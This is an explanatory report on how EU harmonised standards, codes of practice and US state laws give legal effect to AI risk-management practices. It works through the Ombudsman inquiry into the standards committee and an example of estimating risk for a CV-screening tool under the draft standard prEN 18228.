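About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. About a third of the 34 member countries therefore had no one registered, although their national bodies can still vote. Consumer, trade-union and small-business organisations attended, along with non-profit groups such as the 5Rights Foundation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Other groups, including the AI safety organisation SaferAI, attended in national delegations.

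Figures on whose interests the experts represent are much weaker. The European Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The best available source is a voluntary survey from spring 2025, answered by 146 of 195 eligible participants. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

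That would leave industry with less than half, but the survey cannot establish this. If 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, belonged to the non-industry categories, and all 49 people who did not respond worked for companies, the non-industry share of the whole committee would be 74 out of 195, or 38%. ETUC also cautions that the sample may not be representative. The "independents" category is another difficulty, since a self-employed consultant may have a technology company as a client.

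The number of participants is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The EU pays for some of this participation. According to the Commission, its grants to the four officially recognised stakeholder organisations average about €4.2 million a year, which must cover standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

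### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that these standards involve choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

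The European Commission replied in February 2026 that this quotation was incomplete, and accepted a duty to monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission said technical content is up to the standards bodies, as long as they follow EU procedure and the standard meets the law's requirements. It also argued that industry must have a central role, because companies have much of the necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards.

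In a statement, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should not leave the cooperating bodies. Their code of conduct also forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal who said it or whom the speaker works for. In their defence, they pointed to the public enquiry, a committee website and the trade unions' newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

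The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a declaration would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it does not apply to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response to that proposal was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests.

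On 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the European Commission had to demand more openness. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same holds for agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

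The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave finished standards a meaningful review and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which put that request first.

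The finding clears only the Commission, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. The review she considered meaningful compares a standard with the law's requirements, so a standard could pass it and still recommend a poor way of estimating risk if the law doesn't specify a method.

### Whether agreement shows that a technique is sound

A company that uses a technique from a standard may argue that the technique must be sound because a committee of experts agreed on it. This argument holds only if the relevant experts were present, they judged the technique on evidence, and the lack of opposition meant that they agreed on the substance.

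At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission representatives attributed the committee's long delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. Balanced representation would not solve this shortage, because a trade unionist, a manufacturer and a civil servant can represent all the important interests without any of them knowing how to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The committee's survey covered nationality, gender, interests, experience of standardisation and familiarity with the AI Act, but ETUC does not list experience in estimating risks among the topics. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, since they do not know who the experts are.

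Participants can introduce evidence at any point in the process. For example, an expert may bring test results to a working group, and a good editor will take them seriously. But a comment supported by three experiments goes through the same procedure as one supported by a company's preference, and the voting rules give it no more weight. A national body can also vote for a standard without knowing whether anyone has measured the technique's error rate, which a judge applying *Daubert* would ask for.

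The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards comes closer to a scientific test. Under the checklist, standards should contain clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. Checking for reproducibility would reveal a method that gives each company a different answer, but not one that is consistently wrong.

The lack of opposition is also hard to interpret. The unanimous agreement of October 2025 was a poor guide to the national members' views three months later. The formal vote is a better guide, but delegations can vote yes for reasons other than believing the text is correct, such as exhaustion or needing some standard before the legal deadline. Abstentions do not count, so a draft can also pass when many members have no opinion on it.

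Committees can also reach agreement by leaving out whatever they disagree about. If half the experts on a kettle committee want manufacturers to use fault trees and the other half prefer to ask a panel of specialists, both sides can accept a clause that requires "an appropriate method". The committee then has consensus as Guide 2 defines it, because no opposition remains, but it has endorsed neither technique. Time pressure makes such omissions more tempting. The working group on risk management set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish its main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

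Experts' agreement on a standard, even when sincere, is limited to the purpose for which they wrote it. International experts had already agreed on ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI published in 2023, when the European Commission assessed whether it could satisfy the AI Act's quality-management rules. The Commission concluded that it could not, partly because the standard uses a different concept of risk. This was not a mistake by the committee, which had written the standard for a different purpose.

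Committee agreement is still useful evidence that people with conflicting interests can accept a text. A draft that has gone through 1,288 comments is also likely to contain fewer ambiguities and unworkable demands than one that nobody outside the drafting group has read. When a technique has a long record, as fault trees do in engineering, a committee can pass on evidence that others have gathered over decades, and its consensus deserves confidence because of that record. A unanimous vote for a technique with no such record would not make up for the missing tests.

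## How standards and codes gain legal effect

Following a committee's standard brings a legal advantage only if a legislature or public authority has provided for one. The European Union does this formally by requiring authorities to presume that a company following certain standards complies with the law. American states have gone less far. California requires large developers to describe how they use standards, and Texas offers a narrow defence to companies that follow a standard.

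### The European route from request to citation

Since 1985 the EU has confined much of its product legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the route to the Ombudsman in these steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. In 2025 it replaced its original request for AI standards, which predated the final AI Act, with one based on the adopted text.
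2. CEN and CENELEC write and approve the standards through their committee procedure, and report to the Commission every six months.
3. The Commission assesses whether each finished standard satisfies the request and the legal requirements it is supposed to cover.
4. If so, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only this citation gives the standard legal effect. An annex maps the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements so that companies can see which duties the standard covers.

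For some laws the Commission hires consultants to do the assessment, but for the AI Act it chose to use its own staff. Their trial review of the drafts in February 2025 found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

One criterion on their checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. That makes sense for a kettle, because an inspector can measure the cord, but it is awkward for risk management. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which a company runs, so a standard supporting it has to regulate what the company does. The assessment can establish that such a standard has a clear clause on estimating risk, but it is much less suited to establishing that the resulting estimates will be right.

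### What the presumption covers

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* gives a system that conforms to a cited standard the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider whose recruitment tool follows a standard on data quality therefore gains no presumption about human oversight. A provider that follows only part of a standard can gain the presumption for that part.

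Because of this limit, the presumption can make a risk-analysis technique an accepted one only if the cited standard specifies that technique. If a standard required providers to use a fault tree and specified what data to put into it, a provider that did so could rely on the presumption for its choice of technique. If the standard instead required providers to choose a suitable technique and record their reasons, an authority could still argue that the chosen technique was unsuitable and that the provider had therefore not followed the standard.

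Article 40 also leaves unclear whether following EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives a company a presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, the article's first paragraph grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which include risk management. The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3, so on a literal reading, following EN 18286 gives no presumption. The Commission evidently reads the paragraph more broadly, since it requested a standard on quality management. The European Union's July 2026 amendment supports the broader reading because it refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections, though it did not change the first paragraph. A court would probably side with the Commission.

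### How authorities can challenge it

An authority can rebut the presumption by testing the recruitment tool, examining the provider's records and showing that the tool breaches the Act despite conforming to the standard. Because the authority has the burden of proof, the presumption helps the provider most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for rare failures. If neither side can show whether an estimate of one failure in a million is correct, the authority loses.

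Under the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object formally that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction would suit a standard that was sound on most points but had a clause recommending a poor way of estimating probability, because companies would lose the presumption of conformity only for that clause.

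### What a company must prove if it uses another method

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider that uses its own method must show in its technical documentation that the system meets the Act's requirements. It does not have to show that its method is as good as the standard's, although an investigator will probably compare the two.

For some products, departing from the standards has a more immediate effect, because the manufacturer can lose the option of assessing the product itself. Certain product laws allow this self-assessment, without an outside assessor, if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product includes a high-risk AI system can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. Providers of recruitment tools assess themselves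 whether or not they apply the standards, so their choice of method matters mainly if an authority investigates.

Providers of models with systemic risk who follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard face the looser test in Article 55, which gives the Commission considerable discretion to decide what is "adequate".

### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the conditions for these "common specifications". The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

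- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- they insufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights;
- they do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Official Journal cites no standard covering the same requirements and the Commission does not expect it to cite one within a reasonable period.

A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. If it departs from the specification, it must justify that its own solution meets the requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". This is harder than justifying a departure from a harmonised standard, because the company has to match what the specification would achieve. For a risk-analysis technique, it might have to show that its method finds as many hazards as the specified one, and such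 comparisons seldom exist.

Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal any specification it has issued on the same subject, and it cannot issue a new one covering the same requirements. If a cited standard rested on a poor technique, the Commission would presumably have to withdraw the citation before it could write a replacement.

The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications on AI and might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, notes that ten sector-specific EU laws already provide for such specifications, and that the Commission seems increasingly willing to use what began as a narrow fallback. Political responsibility would be clearer for a specification than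 for a standard, because a public institution would have written it. But the Commission would need the scarce expertise in estimating risk that the committee lacks.

### Why the Code of Practice has less effect

The Commission's current request for standards covers high-risk systems, so providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow. Common specifications are not available either, because Article 41 requires the Commission to request a harmonised standard first. The Code of Practice fills this gap. Under recital 117 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), providers should be able to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, while a harmonised standard should give them a presumption of conformity once the AI Office has found it suitable.

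The Code therefore gives signatories a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Commission does not have to presume that they do. If a signatory uses a risk-modelling method that it considers state of the art, the AI Office can disagree without having to rebut a presumption. Signing still has advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

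Article 56 originally let the Commission strengthen a code by approving it through a formal legal act and giving it "general validity within the Union" (earlier text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The phrase's meaning was never clear, and the July 2026 amendment removed this power. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the relevant duties, taking account of the opinion of the member states' representatives on the AI Board, and publishes the result. The legislature reasoned in the amendment's recitals that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" and so do not need formal approval.

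The Code's drafting process helps justify its weaker status. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after several rounds of comments, and they met the companies it regulates in dedicated workshops. National standards bodies did not vote on it, and member states cannot use the formal objection procedure against it. But the experts did not need a committee's consensus, so they could include demands that many participants disliked. A presumption would have given those demands more legal weight than the drafting process could easily support.

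### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

Private organisations write harmonised standards, and for a long time it was unclear whether the standards were law. The Court of Justice settled the question in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed rock under the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swells, and the building cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the rock's supplier, Irish Asphalt. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock.

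The Court held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and that it therefore has jurisdiction to interpret one. It relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring its development and publishing its reference. National courts can now ask the Court what a disputed clause means. If an AI standard required "an appropriate method" because the committee could not agree on a technique, the Court might end up deciding which techniques are appropriate.

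The Court of Justice also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the rock met a general rule of sales law. That rule requires goods to be of good quality and fit for their purpose.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their documents. The Court annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, which form part of EU law. A parent who wants to know whether a toy complies with the law should be able to read the rules, and the same reasoning would apply to a job applicant who wants to know whether a recruitment tool complies.

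The ruling threatens how standards bodies earn money. According to Kommerskollegium, no standards based on ISO or IEC documents had reached the Commission for citation since March 2024. This matters less for EN 18286, which European experts wrote for the AI Act. But the EU prefers to build on international standards where they fit, and IEC 31010 is the established guide to choosing risk-analysis techniques. A committee that wanted to incorporate it into a harmonised standard could face the same dispute over access.

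### How missing standards delayed the law

The duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reported that the committee had struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. The European Union published its amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later.

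The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The Commission had proposed that the duties start a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than these dates. The legislature chose fixed dates instead, so when the law applies does not depend on a private committee's progress.

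The recitals justify the delay on grounds of cost and consistency. Without standards or guidance, companies would have had to work out the requirements themselves, and might have had to redo the work once a standard appeared. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the Act differently. Several member states had not set up their authorities or arrangements for outside assessment in time, so companies there might have had no official body to consult.

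One argument against the delay is that standards are voluntary. A provider can analyse the risks of a recruitment tool without one, and model providers had to meet their own duties from August 2025 with only the Code to guide them. The Commission could also have adopted common specifications when the standards were late, but decided not to. Postponing a law because a committee is late could reward companies that have representatives on the committee and want the law to start later. This is a poor incentive even if nobody stalled the AI standards deliberately.

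The delay may also affect the public for longer than 16 months. The Act generally applies to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Under the amendment's recitals, a provider that has sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model, unchanged, without complying. Suppose one company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. The competitor needs a risk management system, while the first company can sell its unchanged design for years without one. Providers often revise their software, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which revisions count as significant. Under a separate rule, systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

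The strongest reason for the delay is that no authorities were in place to enforce the duties properly. The lack of standards is a weaker reason, because companies will face the same uncertainty about risk analysis in December 2027 if the finished standard leaves the choice of technique to them.

### Disclosure and defences in American states

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer chooses which standards to use, and choosing good ones earns it no presumption of compliance or other legal benefit. But it must comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promises to follow a standard and fails to do so has broken the law, even though the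 standard was voluntary. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise developers to describe standards vaguely, or to promise only to "consider" them.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, makes compliance with a recognised framework part of one legal defence. The Act prohibits a short list of intentional practices, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Compliance alone is not enough, because the company must also discover the violation. If it does so through adversarial testing or a user's complaint, it can use the defence without following any framework.

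Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first adopted, contained a similar defence for companies that discovered and corrected a violation and also complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025 before its duties took effect, and attempts to rewrite it continued. The 2024 text is a useful example of how to draft such a defence, but a company would need to check the law now in force before relying on it.

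Neither defence requires a particular risk-analysis technique. A company in Texas could estimate its risks badly and still substantially comply with the framework.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made commitments to the Trump administration. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a four-point self-regulatory plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Later coverage, such as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in place of xAI.

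On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the main goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Board reviews are also due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

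The companies themselves appear to be writing the minimum standards. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the companies committed to establishing them. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and weak evidence on its own, but its account fits Duball's description of the accord as self-regulation. It is unclear who, if anyone, will approve the standards, or whether the auditors will have to use them. If the companies write them alone, the standards will lack even the limited protections of a standards committee, such as a public enquiry and votes by bodies that do not sell AI. The eight weeks between agreeing the deadline and meeting it also leave little time to test a technique.

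The standards could still acquire legal effect indirectly. Rules that six of the largest AI companies share would be good candidates for "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53. If a developer wrote them into its California framework, the Attorney General could enforce them against that developer. An American judge might also treat them as evidence of industry custom, although *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a company can follow custom and still be liable.

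### When a company follows the standard and still causes harm

None of these routes fully protects a company. They differ in what the company gains in a dispute with a regulator, and they generally do little to protect it against a claim by the person harmed.

| What the company followed | Against the regulator | Against an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| A cited harmonised standard or a common specification (EU) | The authority must prove a breach | Useful evidence, but no immunity |
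| The Code of Practice (EU) | A recognised way to show compliance, and possibly a lower fine | At most, evidence of care |
| Its own published framework (California) | No breach of the duty to follow the framework | At most, evidence of care |
| A recognised framework such as NIST's (Texas) | A defence, if an internal review found the violation | No defence to claims under other laws |
| The White House accord | No formal protection | At most, evidence of industry custom |

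Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a European authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk. The presumption of conformity is therefore more useful to a company for avoiding a finding of fault than for keeping a dangerous product on sale.

Claims for compensation depend on other laws. A woman wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool would probably sue under national equality law, and *James Elliott* suggests that a court would not have to treat conformity with an AI standard as decisive. For physical injury, the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability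 if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but this defence would rarely help a company that followed a harmonised standard, because it could have chosen another method.

Under another defence in the directive, available in most member states, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the same defence in the previous directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, rather than on the industry's practices and safety standards. A company that followed the standard exactly could therefore still lose its case if researchers had already published a technique that would have revealed the defect.

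## What current AI standards say about analysing risk

The benefit to a company of following a standard depends on what the standard requires. Most current AI standards prescribe a process for analysing risk but leave the company to choose the technique and set the criterion for acceptable risk.

The main general documents come from ISO, IEC and NIST. ISO 31000 describes risk management for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts it to AI. The OECD (2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can customise and use alongside ISO 31000.

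| Document | Risk to whom | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | The organisation | A general process |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation | The same process for AI, with lists of typical risk sources |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mainly the organisation | A management system that outsiders can audit |
| IEC 31010 | Whomever the user chooses | A catalogue of about 40 techniques |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | People, organisations and ecosystems | Voluntary goals under four headings: govern, map, measure, manage |
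| ISO 14971 | Patients, users and others | A process for medical devices |

None of the six documents sets an acceptable level of risk. Only IEC 31010 explains techniques in any detail, and it compares them by the data, expertise and effort they need. But its catalogue includes the risk matrix, so being listed there does not prove that a technique gives the right answer. NIST's framework is the most explicit about the limits of measurement. It recommends that companies start with their most significant risks and document those they cannot measure.

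The method in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) combines both AI standards with ISO 31000 and IEC 31010 to check compliance with Article 9 until harmonised standards are ready. This is a reasonable stopgap, but most of these documents define risk differently from the Act.

### Risk to an organisation and risk to people

ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 90 qualified women a year because it misreads career breaks. If one in 100 of them sues and each case costs the company €20,000, the expected cost is

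90 × 0.01 × €20,000 = €18,000 a year.

If repairing the tool would cost €200,000, a company whose objective is profit can record a small risk and leave the tool unrepaired, even though the applicants have lost 90 chances of a job. The company's risk would even fall if the women became less likely to find out why they were rejected.

A company can make respect for applicants' rights one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess the consequences of its systems for individuals and society. But the company decides how much weight to give those consequences. Since ISO 31000 also counts opportunities, faster hiring could offset harm to applicants in the company's analysis.

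The Commission's Joint Research Centre found the ISO documents insufficient for Article 9 because they deal with risks to an organisation rather than to people. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the planned publication date. But Smith notes that the standard is not part of the Act's harmonisation process.

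### The draft European standard for Article 9

The European committee CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18228 to support Article 9. According to its introduction, the standard is based on product-safety risk management, and it follows almost the same sequence of steps as ISO 14971. As in ISO 14971, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify an acceptable level. Its scope excludes risks faced by organisations, and ISO 31000 appears in a one-page annex.

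The original plan for the standard covered more. BSI, the British standards body, announced that it would include checklists of AI risk sources, harms and countermeasures. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg overview, now lists a checklist as a separate technical report, still under development. A Slovenian summary in the standards catalogue also lists methods for determining whether a set of measures will reduce risk to an acceptable level, but the English scope of May 2026 covers only terminology, principles and a process. The Slovenian text probably reflects an earlier version, since ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that a revised scope was awaiting approval.

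As of December 2026, the risk standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It went to the national members for enquiry on 7 May. Finland collected comments until 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and Germany invited comments on a German and English version of CEN-CENELEC's text from 11 September to 11 November. The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was cited in the Official Journal about 11 weeks after publication. At the same pace, companies could rely on prEN 18228 from mid-June 2027, less than six months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

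### A CV-screening system under the draft

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical CV-screening system. Software extracts each applicant's education and experience from the CV, converts the text into numbers, scores its similarity to the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then makes the final decision. Suppose a provider sells such a system to employers who receive 100,000 applications a year. The figures in this example are invented.

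#### Finding hazards

Under clause 6.2 of the draft, the provider starts with the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose here is to help recruiters review applications. A foreseeable misuse is that a recruiter with 500 applications reads the top 20 and rejects the rest unread.

Next the provider looks for hazards and the scenarios in which they lead to harm. One hazard is that the software treats a career break as missing experience. In one scenario, a woman who spent two years caring for a child gets a lower score and drops out of the top 20, so nobody reads her CV. The draft has a five-page annex with examples of how hazards lead to harm. The draft also counts people as vulnerable if their livelihood depends on a system's decisions, even temporarily, so many job applicants would qualify.

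No clause or annex is devoted to a technique for finding risks, so the provider has to choose one. A checklist of known problems would probably include bias against women but might omit a fault that garbles two-column CVs. Interviews with rejected applicants might reveal it, but they cost more.

The search is harder if the provider builds on another company's general-purpose model, because the provider may not get the technical information it needs. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for providers. These questions can direct attention to a hazard, but they do not supply a calculation. The researchers leave quantitative evaluation of their toolkit to future work.

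#### Estimating the risk

Risk estimation takes up about two of the draft's 71 pages. Suppose that 6% of the applications come from women with a career break, and that 20% of these women are qualified enough for the shortlist. The software wrongly excludes 10% of the qualified women because of the break, and recruiters notice a quarter of these errors:

100,000 × 0.06 × 0.20 = 1,200 qualified women with a break;

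1,200 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 90 wrongful rejections a year.

The probability of harm is then 0.09% per application, 7.5% for each qualified woman with a break, and close to 100% for the tool harming someone during the year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the Act's definition of risk does not settle which event a probability should refer to. They call exploiting this ambiguity "risk hacking" and recommend estimating risk under several interpretations. The draft standard uses the same definition, so a provider that wants its risk to look small can report the 0.09% figure.

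The provider must also grade severity, which the draft defines as a measure of possible consequences. A note says the measure need not be a number. One provider might call a wrongful rejection minor because the applicant can apply elsewhere, while another might call it serious because she has been unemployed for a year.

The committee is also writing a standard on bias, prEN 18283. The May draft of prEN 18228 does not make that standard part of its own requirements, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that prEN 18228 does. The only standard the draft incorporates in this way covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so a provider can follow the draft without adopting the bias standard's methods.

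#### Setting the criterion

Clause 4.4 covers the risk acceptability criteria. Suppose the provider decides that the tool may reject no more than 2% of the qualified applicants in any group because of a characteristic irrelevant to the job. A tool with a rate of 7.5% fails, but an identical tool from a competitor that sets its limit at 10% passes.

The draft includes an annex on objective evidence for such criteria and recommends consultation, which can include groups representing the people affected. Consultation might reveal that applicants consider even 2% too high, but the provider still has to choose the number. A 2% limit can be objective in the sense that an outsider can check whether the tool meets it, but this does not show that 2% is the right limit.

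#### Controlling and testing

When a tool fails, the provider has to reduce the risk by following the hierarchy of measures in clause 9.1. Under Article 9, design changes come first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The provider therefore cannot just warn recruiters about career breaks if it could feasibly redesign the scoring.

Suppose it does so and then tests the new version on 500 CVs from qualified women with a break, each paired with a copy that has no break. In ten cases, or 2%, the software excludes only the CV with the break. If recruiters still notice a quarter of the errors, the final rate is 1.5%, which meets the criterion.

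But ten errors in 500 could easily be a lucky result. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of sampling error, runs from about 1% to almost 4%, so the final rate could be nearly 3%. The provider must choose whether to compare its criterion with the best estimate or with the upper end of the range. Gasiola and colleagues describe both approaches and warn that some ways of estimating probability reward providers for knowing less. If a provider assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed, it can lower its estimate by collecting less data. Using the upper end removes this incentive, because a smaller test produces a wider range.

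The assumption that recruiters notice a quarter of the errors also needs evidence. Testing in real-world conditions, which clause 8.3 covers, could supply some. But recruiters who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual, so the result may overstate the share of errors they notice.

#### Adding up what remains

Clause 10 requires the provider to evaluate the overall residual risk, meaning everything that remains after the controls. Suppose the tool also wrongly rejects 1.5% of qualified applicants with foreign degrees. Each of the two risks meets the 2% criterion. If the errors are independent, a woman with both a career break and a foreign degree faces a risk of

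1 − 0.985 × 0.985 ≈ 3%.

The draft has a separate process for setting a criterion for overall residual risk, but the provider must decide how to combine risks and whose combined risk to calculate. If the provider calculated it for the average applicant, the risk would look much smaller than hers.

Clause 12 requires the provider to collect and review information about the system once it is sold and in use. Employers rarely learn that someone they rejected was qualified, so an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

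### Whether harm to a fundamental right has a probability

Unlike the AI Act, the draft standard defines harm. Its definition includes any "interference" with a fundamental right, meaning an impairment of the protection the right provides, even if nobody suffers a loss. In the draft's example, someone who reads your personal information without consent interferes with your privacy, whether or not this has further consequences.

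This definition can greatly change the estimate for the CV tool. If the harm is losing a place on the shortlist, the original version harms 90 women a year. If the harm is being assessed by a biased system, it affects all 6,000 women with a career break, including the 4,800 who were not qualified, with a probability of 100%. A provider has to answer the legal question of what counts as interference before it can calculate the risk.

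Lawyers traditionally ask whether someone has respected a right or violated it, rather than how likely a violation is. Some rights are absolute, and others are qualified, meaning that the law permits interference under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) applies this legal approach to the Commission's own proposals, telling officials to assess whether a limitation on rights is necessary and proportionate, and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. On this view, multiplying probability by severity is the wrong test, because a company cannot justify discrimination by showing that it is rare.

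Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that many rights have no natural unit of measurement. They note that the Commission concluded, in its impact assessment of the proposed Act, that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. But courts already grade interferences with rights when they decide whether a limitation is proportionate, and sometimes assign them a monetary value. An EU court awarded one man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data. Where money is unsuitable, an analyst can still rank interferences by severity.

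They favour assessing severity first and considering probability only for interferences that are severe enough. They argue that the Act already works this way, because it bans some practices regardless of how often they would cause harm. Multiplying severity by probability could make a grave but unlikely interference look minor. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also proposes two steps, but in a different order, first estimating the size of the risk from specific scenarios and then weighing it against the system's benefits.

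Both proposals are more workable than treating rights as unmeasurable. A provider that has defined the event and has enough data can count how often its tool excludes a qualified woman, so in hiring, probability is easier to assess than severity. Severity can be ranked, but ranks cannot be added or multiplied. A provider that calls one harm "moderate" and another "serious" still needs a rule for comparing 90 moderate harms with one serious harm.

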